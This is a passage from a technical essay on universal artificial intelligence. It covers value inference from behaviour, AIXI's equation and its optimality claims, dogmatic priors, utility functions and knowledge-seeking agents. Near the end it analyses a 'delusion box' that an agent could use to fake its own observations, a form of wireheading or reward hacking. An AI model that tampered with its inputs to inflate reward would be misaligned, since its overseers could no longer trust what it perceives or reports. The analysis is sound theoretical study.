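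Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a less obvious account, in which the observer gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ would do and 0 for anything else. A planner that maximizes only its immediate reward then reproduces $\pi$ exactly.

A preference for simple explanations favoured a goal over a long table of choices in the previous section, but it doesn't rule out accounts that seem contrived, such as a planner that dislikes A but always does the opposite of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such accounts are among the simplest, because they take so little to build. Suppose the shortest pair of planner and reward that fits the policy takes 500 bits. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more bits, for the instruction to run one on the other. Turning that program into a planner that ignores rewards takes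 another line, and the zero reward takes almost nothing. If these steps add 20 bits altogether, the account with no preferences takes at most 520 bits, which is within 20 bits of the shortest. Reversing the signs is just as easy. For any pair $(p, R)$, the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits equally well, where $-p$ is the planner that flips the sign of its reward before using it.

The argument depends on a programming language in which such steps are short. One can design a language where they aren't, or where the intended pair is the single symbol 0. Penalizing running time, as the speed prior does, doesn't get rid of the problem either, because a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy does.

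If the intended split were the shortest, those 20 bits could lead Solomonoff's prior to favour it over the account with no preferences by a factor of about a million, which most people would consider an acceptable result. The proofs show only that the degenerate accounts keep some fixed share of the weight, however much data comes in. Armstrong and Mindermann say that it is a conjecture that the intended split does worse than the degenerate accounts.

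They argue for it by pointing out that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that changing the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. An account of someone's preferences would then contain information about who wrote it, in addition to everything in the policy. This makes the conjecture plausible for people, but much less so for the door observer, whose intended split is short.

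The theorem doesn't undermine the previous section's argument from economy. If the shortest program for the observer's choices searches for the door with the best chance of A, then the planner in the account with no preferences contains that whole search, including its criterion. The goal is still in the program, but as part of the planner instead of the reward. The prior doesn't determine which part of the program to call a value.

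Looking inside an agent's program might reveal its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, which only four tens can beat, and Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she wants the money, her procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the procedure would know which reward Alice had, provided that the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, but the variables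 in a learned program have no labels.

### Further assumptions, and whether induction could supply them

The usual reply is to assume more about the planner. If we assume that it chooses logistically with a known steadiness, Skalse and colleagues' result applies, and the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and redistribution. This rules out the reading with the signs reversed. It also rules out the reading with no preferences, unless the observer chooses between all its options at random.

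The answer depends on how accurate the assumption is, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely optimal or logistic choosers. Suppose someone always underestimates how long a job will take and arrives late. If we allow only for random slips, we will infer that the person likes being late, and more data will strengthen that conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the reply in principle, and they call the extra assumptions it needs normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly counts as rational. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. One approach Armstrong and Mindermann mention starts from a planner that is close to logistic and lets it adapt to systematic errors. This seems a sensible compromise, though it still relies on the starting point.

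Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, is more optimistic. She imagines an alien species with values and biases unlike ours. The aliens cooperate fully, and thousands of brilliant people study them for generations. She thinks these people would surely come to understand the aliens' values satisfactorily, and could then do the same with a second species and a third. By then the work would resemble the discovery of physical laws, which was also vague and intuitive before Solomonoff induction gave it a mathematical form. So, she argues, the discovery of values should have a mathematical form too. She finds the alternative, that nobody can understand the values of a different kind of mind, about as credible as the idea that nobody else is conscious.

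The comparison with physics is weakest where Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies. A wrong law of physics eventually makes a wrong prediction, but a wrong split into planner and reward may predict exactly what the right one does. More data therefore reduce the effect that the choice of universal machine has on predictions, but not its effect on the choice between two such splits. Asking the aliens doesn't avoid this, because their answers are more behaviour. All reasonable ways of setting up the inference might still agree closely enough, as Kosoy expects. She would look for the utility function that the agent pursues most intelligently. That criterion needs a limit on how complicated the utility function may be, because any agent perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what it does.

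Committees show another difficulty. If a committee's members always reached efficient compromises, their decisions would maximise some weighted sum of what each of them wants, and one could hope to infer that sum. Real committees often don't. To say what such a committee wants, one would have to work out what it would decide after much more discussion, and the same may be true of a single person. Kosoy thinks that the right inference would give most weight to decisions made after long deliberation, and so recover the considered preference. She may be right that such a procedure exists, and her thought experiment supports that. But the researchers in it use their own sense of what a mistake is, and the thought experiment doesn't show that short programs and data could replace that sense.

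### From a policy to a model of the world

So far the environment was known and the reward was unknown. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers the reverse problem of inferring the environment from an agent's goals and policy. It proves that the policy of a sufficiently general agent determines the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

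The conditions are strict. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must be deterministic, see the full state, have at least two actions, and take a goal as an input. For every goal made of at most $n$ steps in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

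The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose the state is the last picture, and the left door shows A with probability 0.9. The agent can satisfy its goal in two ways. It can start with the left door and then see A at most $k$ times in its next 20 uses of the left door, or it can start with the right door and then see A more than $k$ times in its next 20 uses of the left door. For $k = 17$, the second outcome has probability 0.68, so an optimal agent starts with the right door. For $k = 18$, it has probability only 0.39, so the agent starts with the left. The switch at 18 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.9 for the probability of A, and finding it requires observing only the agent's first move for each $k$.

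For a true probability $P$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.06 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.02 for goals of up to 501. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the conditions, but the average error still fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal length. They also prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

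This doesn't help much with the original problem, because neither method works from a policy alone. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires the environment to infer the goal, and Richens and colleagues' method requires the goals to infer the environment. Their method also requires the agent's responses to a series of goals set by someone else, but a single observer's stream records only what the observer did in pursuit of the goals it actually had. Richens and colleagues add that the agent need not use the model encoded in its policy for planning.

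*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions. The agent may now choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, it could decide every bet by tossing a coin, so nothing could be inferred from its choices. Below that, the estimate works but is less precise. For $P = 0.9$ and goals of 101 steps, the bound on the error is about 0.08 when $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.19 when $\delta = 0.49$. A separate result for deterministic agents shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the original bets combine a huge number.

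The agent also no longer needs to see the state. The theorem holds even when every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. For the goals in the proof, the agent only has to place the right bet with its first action and then move at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals refer to observations instead, the result fails, and an agent can be optimal without its policy encoding the hidden world. An agent that receives its rewards through its percepts has goals about observations, and Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world one could recover from its policy.

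## How AIXI joins induction to choice

The last two sections started with an observer that already had a policy, and worked out what it values from a model of its percepts. AIXI instead receives rewards as part of its percepts, so they don't have to be inferred, and calculates the policy. Unlike a model of a stream of percepts, AIXI's model predicts what would follow each action, but not which action AIXI will take.

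### The equation and how to read it

At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $m$ is the last time step considered, and "arg max" means the action that gives the highest value. Hutter (2003) obtains this formula in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* from the Bellman equation for a known environment by replacing that environment with a universal mixture.

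The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over programs $q$ that print the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment. The percepts include those that have already arrived, so the sum excludes any program that got one of them wrong. The remaining programs have weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, as in the universal distribution $M$, which this sum extends to programs that read actions. The bracket before this sum adds up the rewards along one possible future. The sum over $e_m$ averages over the last percept, the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best last action given everything before it, and the same two operations repeat back to the present step.

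Suppose only two programs, each three bits long, still fit the history, and two steps remain. A safe action gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs. A risky action gives a reward of 1 each time under one program (the rich world) and 0 each time under the other (the poor world).

If the agent starts with the risky action and gets 1, only the rich world's program still fits. A second risky action brings the total reward to 2, which contributes $2 \times 1/8 = 0.25$, while the safe action would contribute $1.6 \times 1/8 = 0.2$. If the first risky action gives 0 instead, the best continuation is the safe action, which contributes $0.6 \times 1/8 = 0.075$. The risky start therefore has a value of $0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325$. If the agent starts with the safe action, both programs still fit. Repeating the safe action gives $1.2 \times 1/4 = 0.3$, more than the 0.275 from switching to the risky action.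 So AIXI starts with the risky action. Dividing the values of the two starts by the total weight of 1/4 gives expected rewards of 1.3 and 1.2, but the formula omits this division because it doesn't change which action has the higher value.

The maxima and sums have to alternate because each action may depend on the percepts before it but not on those after it. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could get at most 1.2, by playing safe twice. An agent that knew from the start which world it was in would get 2 in the rich world and 1.2 in the poor one, or 1.6 on average, and AIXI's 1.3 lies between these two results. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares this alternation to minimax, the standard way to search through the moves of a game. AIXI averages over percepts where minimax uses the opponent's best reply.

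At the first step the risky action has the lower expected reward, 0.5 against 0.6. AIXI takes it anyway because the result will improve the next choice. The formula has no separate term that rewards exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the trade-off in acting under uncertainty "automatically, or rather, implicitly". The benefit grows with the number of steps left to use what the agent has learned. With ten steps to go, starting with the risky action gives an expected total reward of 7.7, compared with 6 for always taking the safe action.

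The formula doesn't determine the last step $m$, which Hutter regards as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. Letting $m$ go to infinity can leave the agent with no reward. In one of his examples, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row may then take $l$ days off, and only the days off bring any reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. With an infinite lifetime, more work now always allows a longer holiday later, so the agent works forever and gets nothing. Discounting later rewards avoids this, but then the discount factor is arbitrary.

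### Actions as inputs

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines connected by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape. The programs in AIXI's mixture model the environment, so they read actions as input and don't have to predict them.

Such programs define a chronological semimeasure, written $\nu(e_1 \dots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t)$. It takes the actions as input and gives the probability of the percepts, and "chronological" means that no percept depends on a later action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, stress that it is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. For the two doors from the earlier sections, a joint distribution might give probability 0.8 to the left door and then 0.9 to picture A. The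 chronological semimeasure keeps the 0.9 but assigns no probability to the choice of door.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how to convert any joint semimeasure into a chronological one by multiplying the probabilities of the percepts and leaving out those of the actions. Every chronological semimeasure comes from some joint one in this way. However, the correspondence seems to fail if both semimeasures must be ones that a program can approximate from below, as AIXI's are.

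Treating actions as inputs loses nothing that matters for learning about the environment, provided that our beliefs about the policy and the environment are independent. Suppose we are unsure about both, with prior weights $w(\pi)$ for the policies and $w(\nu)$ for the environments. For a history $h$, let $\pi(h)$ be the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in it, and $\nu(h)$ the product of the environment's probabilities for the percepts. Bayes' rule then gives

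$$P(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)\,\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\pi(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h)\,\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\pi(h)} = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h)}$$

The sum over policies is the same for every environment, so it cancels. The remaining formula contains no policy and is the one Leike and Hutter use for the weights of environments after a history.

For example, suppose the left door shows A with probability either 0.9 or 0.2, and a visitor takes that door with probability either 0.8 or 0.5. In each case we think the two values are equally likely. The visitor goes left and sees A. The average probability of going left, 0.65, multiplies the weights of both hypotheses about the door, so it cancels when we normalize. The probability that the door shows A with probability 0.9 therefore rises from 0.5 to $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or about 0.82, the same figure we would get if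 we ignored the visitor's habits.

The cancellation fails if the beliefs are not independent. Suppose the visitor knows the building, and goes left with probability 0.8 if the left door is good and 0.5 if it isn't. Then going left is itself evidence about the door, and the same observation raises the chance that the door is good to $0.72/(0.72+0.10)$, or about 0.88.

AIXI never draws this second kind of conclusion, because it treats each of its actions as an intervention, something it sets and that carries no evidence about the environment. This is reasonable for an agent that works out its action from the history alone, because the action then adds no information to the history. It is less clearly reasonable if the environment includes the agent's own hardware or a copy of its program, and AIXI's model leaves out AIXI itself. Hutter couldn't rule out one alternative, which is to put the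 universal distribution over actions and percepts jointly and then condition on the actions.

Because the policy cancels, we can describe how AIXI learns without mentioning how it chooses. The proof that its predictions converge uses the same argument as Solomonoff's, with the actions as what Hutter calls "pure spectators". In the model of percepts two sections ago, by contrast, the policy was a factor in every term of the sum. AIXI's mixture gives predictions of reward for every course of action, but we can't tell from the mixture alone which course AIXI will take.

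### Why predictions don't determine a choice

Hutter writes that active systems, such as those that play games, "cannot be reduced to induction systems". He doesn't prove this, and in one sense the formula seems to count against it, because every probability in it comes from the predictive mixture. But the formula also needs three things that the data don't supply, namely the instruction to maximise, a rule for which part of the percept is the reward, and the last step $m$.

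Leike and Hutter mention an agent that shows how much depends on the instruction to maximise reward. This "twin sister" of AIXI has the same mixture, and so makes the same predictions, but it minimises expected reward. In the two-world example, the twin also starts with the risky action, because it too benefits from finding out which world it is in. It then does the opposite of AIXI, switching to the safe action after a reward of 1 and repeating the risky one after a reward of 0. The expected total reward of this plan is 0.8, compared with 1.1 for the twin's best plan that starts with the safe action.

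An agent that seeks reward can still go wrong if it looks only one step ahead. If it always takes the action with the highest predicted next reward, it chooses the safe action, with a predicted reward of 0.6, over the risky one, with 0.5. The safe action gives the same reward in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing about which world it is in and faces the same comparison at the next step.

In passive cases, such as the umbrella example, this greedy rule is the best one. Hutter treats prediction as a special case of acting, in which the action is a guess at the next bit of a sequence and the reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can work out the bit from its guess and the reward, so it needs no other observation. For example, if it guesses 0 and gets no reward, the bit was 1. It has no reason to explore, because it learns the bit whichever guess it makes.

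For this passive case Hutter proved a strong guarantee. Let $L_n(\mu)$ be the expected total loss over $n$ steps of a predictor that knows the true distribution $\mu$, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $L_n(\xi)$ be the loss of the universal predictor. Then

$$L_n(\xi) - L_n(\mu) \;\le\; 2\ln 2\; K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_n(\mu)\,\ln 2\; K(\mu)}$$

Suppose the source takes 100 bits to describe and the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors in 100,000 steps. The universal predictor makes at most about 1,800 more, or fewer than two extra errors per hundred steps. Over longer runs, the average number of extra errors per step shrinks towards zero.

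No such bound in terms of $K(\mu)$ holds for agents that act. Hutter shows this with two environments. In one, a first action of 1 leads to heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1, and a first action of 0 leads to hell, where there is never any reward. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Both environments have very short descriptions, but an agent that doesn't know which one it is in can't find out before its first action, which determines all its later rewards. An informed agent gets a total of $m$, but an uninformed agent that picks a definite first action gets nothing in one of the environments. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets $m/2$ on average in each.

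Even without traps, an agent may make many errors before it finds the right action. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of a large number of actions brings a reward, and the agent can keep taking that action once it has found it. With about a million possible actions, the right one takes about 20 bits to specify, but in the worst case the agent has to try nearly all the others first. A predictor would see the right answer after its first mistake, whereas a failed action here rules out only itself, so the number of errors can be as high as $2^{K(\mu)}$ up to a constant factor. Hutter points out that such a bound can still become useful if the percepts contain hints. For example, if a note on the wall leaves only three bits of the answer unknown, the agent makes at most about eight errors from then on.

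Even on an ordinary prediction problem, the error bound proved for AIXI is much weaker than the one for passive prediction. For a fixed computable sequence whose description length $K$ is 20 bits, the passive bound allows about 28 errors. For AIXI looking one step ahead, Hutter could prove only a bound of about $2^{20}$, again up to a constant factor. AIXI isn't told that its reward depends on whether its guess matches a bit. Some of its hypotheses predict a reward for one guess and imply nothing about the other, so a mistake may eliminate only one program, whereas each mistake by the passive predictor eliminates about half of the total weight. Hutter suspected that AIXI does much better than its bound, because he could not find a sequence on which it made more than roughly $K$ errors.

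### Deriving beliefs from choices

The account so far adds choice to a theory of prediction. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, start with choice instead. They place requirements on what an agent chooses, without assuming that it has beliefs, and derive universal induction from these requirements.

The agent must express its guess about a sequence as a program for some reference machine. The possible explanations of the data are then programs too, and a bet assigns a payoff to each program that might be producing the sequence. If a rational agent accepts a bet, it must reject the reverse of that bet, unless it is indifferent. If it would accept two bets, it must accept any combination of positive multiples of them. It must also accept any bet that can't lose, and strictly prefer taking a bet that wins whatever happens.

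Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent chooses as if it assigned a probability $p_j$ to each program. It accepts any bet whose probability-weighted sum of payoffs is positive and rejects any bet for which that sum is negative. For example, suppose there are two programs, and the agent will risk 2 to win 3 on the first but refuses to risk 1 to win 1 on it. Its probability for the first program must then lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Geometrically, the acceptable and unacceptable bets form two convex regions that a flat surface can separate, and the probabilities describe the tilt of that surface.

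This gives the agent beliefs but does not specify which ones. A principle of indifference sets the starting weights by giving each symbol in a code equal odds. For example, suppose a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If a first bit separates vegetables from fruit and a second separates apples from oranges, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If each object has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, all three get 1/3. When the codes are programs for a universal machine, the same rule gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the result is Solomonoff's distribution. A last principle, time consistency, requires that an observation which agrees with the chosen program not change the choice. It follows that the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule.

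Sunehag and Hutter reach AIXI by replacing sequences with environments that respond to actions, and guesses with policies. If policy $i$ would earn a total reward of $R_{ij}$ in environment $j$, the same conditions on bets imply that the agent should pick the policy with the largest $\sum_j p_j R_{ij}$. This rule is AIXI's, except that it maximizes over whole policies instead of single actions.

The derivation shows that an agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it had a predictive distribution, so induction follows from rational choice. But the payoffs $R_{ij}$ are given from the start, and the four principles don't specify what counts as a reward, so they derive beliefs from preferences, not the reverse. The principles also rely on the reference machine, as the carrot example shows. The conditions on bets yield ordinary probabilities only under a technical assumption that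 the stakes shrink towards zero for programs far down the list. Sunehag and Hutter concede that this assumption is somewhat restrictive for environments, and say that a different kind of condition can replace it.

### What AIXI learns, and how the machine can mislead it

According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI's predictions converge on-policy, meaning that it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

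The two worlds illustrate the problem if we lower the probability of the rich one to 0.1. Suppose the agent lives forever with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, and we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. Always playing safe is worth 0.6. Trying the risky action is worth 1 if the world is rich. If it is poor, the agent loses one step's reward and then plays safe, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. The average is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.54 = 0.586$, slightly less than 0.6, so the agent plays safe. It then learns nothing about the risky action and makes the same calculation forever. If the world is rich, the agent predicts every percept it receives perfectly but misses a reward of 0.4 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it would have tried the risky action and learned which world it was in.

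The agent made a sensible bet given its prior, but that prior depends on the choice of universal machine, so the result may not be just bad luck. In prediction, the choice matters less as data come in. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* notes that any two universal mixtures of environments also agree up to a constant factor. But an agent's actions affect what data it receives, so a constant factor may be enough to keep it from getting the data that would make the choice matter less.

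Leike and Hutter construct two universal machines that show how severe this problem can be. The first is for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. Every program on this machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. A 1 swaps the two actions at that step, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions reaches the programs with equal total weight. With one step left in the original two-world example, the safe action would be worth 0.6 and the risky one 0.5, but averaging over the swaps makes both worth 0.55. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The construction is artificial, since no program is shorter than the agent's lifetime, and it stops working if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

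The second construction, the dogmatic prior, is more worrying. It takes any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new mixture assigns this environment a weight of $1/2$ and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. It is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

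While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights. The threat keeps $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total weight. Deviating brings a reward only if the threat is false, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent assigns the threat a probability of about 99 per cent, and it will stick to $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to be worth more than 0.01.

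Simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes a prefix of only about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A predictor would quickly overcome this disadvantage, but AIXI never does, because the threat deters it from running the only experiment that could show whether the threat is real.

Leike and Hutter apply this to the prediction game, using a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior follows this policy and scores one third, while random guessing would score one half. AIXI avoids this if it looks only one step ahead, because a later punishment then doesn't affect its choice. But such a short horizon would make it useless in other problems.

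These priors are adversarial, and nobody would choose them on purpose, but there is no satisfactory definition of a reasonable machine that would rule them out. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short prefixes, but observe that this only moves the problem to choosing the reference machine.

### Which claims to optimality survive

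In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal" and offered several precise claims in support. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy does. If policy B differs from policy A after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to any policy that acts as A does and 0 to any other. B does worse than A in that environment, so B doesn't do at least as well as A in every environment.

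AIXI also achieves the highest score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. The measure is a policy's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. *From AGI to ASI* calls AIXI the upper bound for this measure by definition, but Leike and Hutter prove that if the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score almost as low as possible and an agent that always does nothing can score almost as high as possible.

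| Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Highest expected reward under its own mixture | True by definition |
| Correct value for its own policy in the long run | True |
| Pareto optimality | True of every policy |
| Highest Legg–Hutter intelligence | True only relative to a machine |
| Value approaches the best achievable in every computable environment | Impossible for any agent |
| The average shortfall from the best value goes to zero | False for AIXI, but achievable by exploring more |

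BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore obtained by adding exploration, meets the last criterion on any universal machine, but it has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the criterion by walking into a trap, since the best achievable value inside a trap is low. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that the criterion is a good standard, and they conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

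Stronger results hold for smaller classes of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where the latest state contains all the relevant information and the agent can always recover from a mistake, an agent like AIXI approaches the best possible value if it looks further and further ahead. This suggests that the failures come from traps and insufficient exploration rather than from combining prediction with maximisation. Hutter also suggested regarding AIXI as optimal by construction, as statisticians do with the Bayesian solution for choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. This seems the most defensible reading, and Sunehag and Hutter's principles support it, but it makes AIXI only as good as its prior.

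*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* called AIXI's actions limit computable, but *On the Computability of AIXI* later proved that they are not if AIXI discounts its rewards, has no last step and uses Hutter's original definition of value. If we instead define value recursively, as the Bellman equation does, a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best is limit computable.

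## Taking away the rewards: values built from the predictive model

AIXI's predictions determine its actions only after someone adds an instruction to maximise, a rule for finding the reward in each percept, and a final time step. If we remove the reward, so that a percept is only an observation, the agent needs something else to maximise. A designer can supply a utility function, or the agent can compute one from its predictive model. If that computation needed no further choices, a universal model would be enough to determine a value function.

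### Utilities over histories

The simplest replacement for reward is a function $u(h)$ that assigns a utility to every history. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use one to define a general agent, which gives a history the value

$$v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_e \rho(e \mid ha)\,v(hae)$$

Here $\rho$ is the predictive mixture and $w$ is the weight the agent gives to utility at this step. If $u(h)$ is the latest reward and $\rho$ is the universal mixture, the agent is AIXI. If $u(h)$ is 1 when the agent reaches some goal and 0 otherwise, no percept needs to contain a reward.

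Some utility functions have no best policy. Alex Mennen gives an example in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012). Pressing a button for the first time at step $n$ has utility $1 - 1/n$, and never pressing it has utility 0. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, and an agent that reasons this way never presses. Wyeth and Hutter prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that events late enough in a history can change its utility only slightly.

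Unbounded utilities cause a different problem. Under certain assumptions, they leave the expected utility of every policy undefined (de Blanc, 2009, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*). Suppose that for each length $\ell$ some program describes a world with utility $4^\ell$. Its weight is $2^{-\ell}$, so it contributes $2^\ell$ to the expectation. Longer programs then contribute more than shorter ones, and the sum does not converge.

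Even a well-behaved utility over histories depends only on what the agent sees and does. Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a device that the agent can program to change all its observations before it receives them. Their goal-seeking agent halves the utility of success for each step of delay. If the agent could satisfy its goal with three fake observations, but would need ten steps without the box, then success through the box has $2^7 = 128$ times the utility. The agent therefore uses the box once the probability that it exists exceeds 1/128.

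Mennen proposes to define utility over programs instead. AIXI's equation already sums over programs, so one can move the utility inside that sum and let it depend on both the program and the actions. A program that simulates a garden with a ripe fruit can then have a higher utility than a program that only draws a picture of one, even though both print the same percepts. Mennen concludes that there is no danger of such an agent faking its inputs. That seems too strong, because the utility function would have to recognise a fruit in any program, without labels. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* also favours computing utility from the agent's model of the world, and points out that a wrong model causes simpler failures, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

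Defining utility over programs also takes us further from the original question. A model of percepts adds the weights of all programs that print the same thing, so it no longer distinguishes the garden from the picture. This kind of utility function needs that distinction.

### Seeking knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI" that needs neither rewards nor a teacher. It acts to learn as much as possible about its environment, and its utility comes directly from its predictive model.

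In Ring and Orseau's version, the utility of a history is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, counted only at one step a fixed distance ahead. If every hypothesis is a deterministic program, $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history, so the agent minimises it by ruling out as much weight as possible. Suppose four programs have weight 1/4 each, and the agent can open one of two drawers. The first drawer contains a different object under each program, so opening it leaves one program and $\rho(h) = 1/4$. The second contains a key under three of the programs and a coin under the fourth, so opening it leaves an expected weight of $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$. The agent therefore opens the first drawer.

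A variant uses $-\log \rho(h)$, the surprise of the history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this agent entropy-seeking, because the expected surprise is the entropy of what the agent will see. The entropy is 2 bits for the first drawer and 0.81 bits for the second, so this agent makes the same choice.

Both versions have trouble with noise. Suppose a screen shows one of eight pictures at random each time the agent looks at it, and a closed door hides a fixed picture, equally likely to be A or B. Every look at the screen gives 3 bits of surprise, while looking behind the door gives 1 bit the first time and nothing afterwards. Ten looks at the screen are worth 30 bits, but nine at the screen and one behind the door are worth only 28, so an entropy-seeking agent never opens the door.

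*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, contains an experiment of this kind. The agents started in a grid world next to a tile that emits uniformly random percepts from a large alphabet. The agents that use $-\rho(h)$ and $-\log \rho(h)$ stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. A third agent, designed to deal with noise, ignored the tile. It comes from *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013).

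This information-seeking agent values changes in its beliefs about the environment. If $h'$ is a continuation of the history $h$, the information it has gained is

$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

where $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$. The agent maximises the expectation of this sum, which equals the entropy of the percepts minus the entropy that would remain if it already knew the environment. The screen gives 3 minus 3 bits, or nothing. The door gives 1 minus 0, so the agent opens it at once. When all hypotheses are deterministic there is nothing to subtract, and the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents have the same values.

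These agents have better guarantees than AIXI. Leike and Hutter report that in all deterministic computable environments, both agents eventually achieve nearly the best possible value by their own standard. No agent can have that guarantee for rewards. According to Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, the information-seeking agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, even in random environments. AIXI generally learns only about the actions it takes.

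The dogmatic prior suggests why. It kept AIXI on a policy $\pi$ by assigning odds of 99 to 1 that departing would end all reward. A knowledge-seeking agent with the same prior may also follow $\pi$ for a while. But in a deterministic world its predictions for the next few steps become almost certain, so following $\pi$ teaches it less and less, even if the reward for doing so never runs out. Departing would settle whether the threat is real, which at those odds is expected to give about 0.08 bits of information. Eventually the agent expects to learn less than that in total by staying on $\pi$, so it departs.

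### The opposite value from the same model

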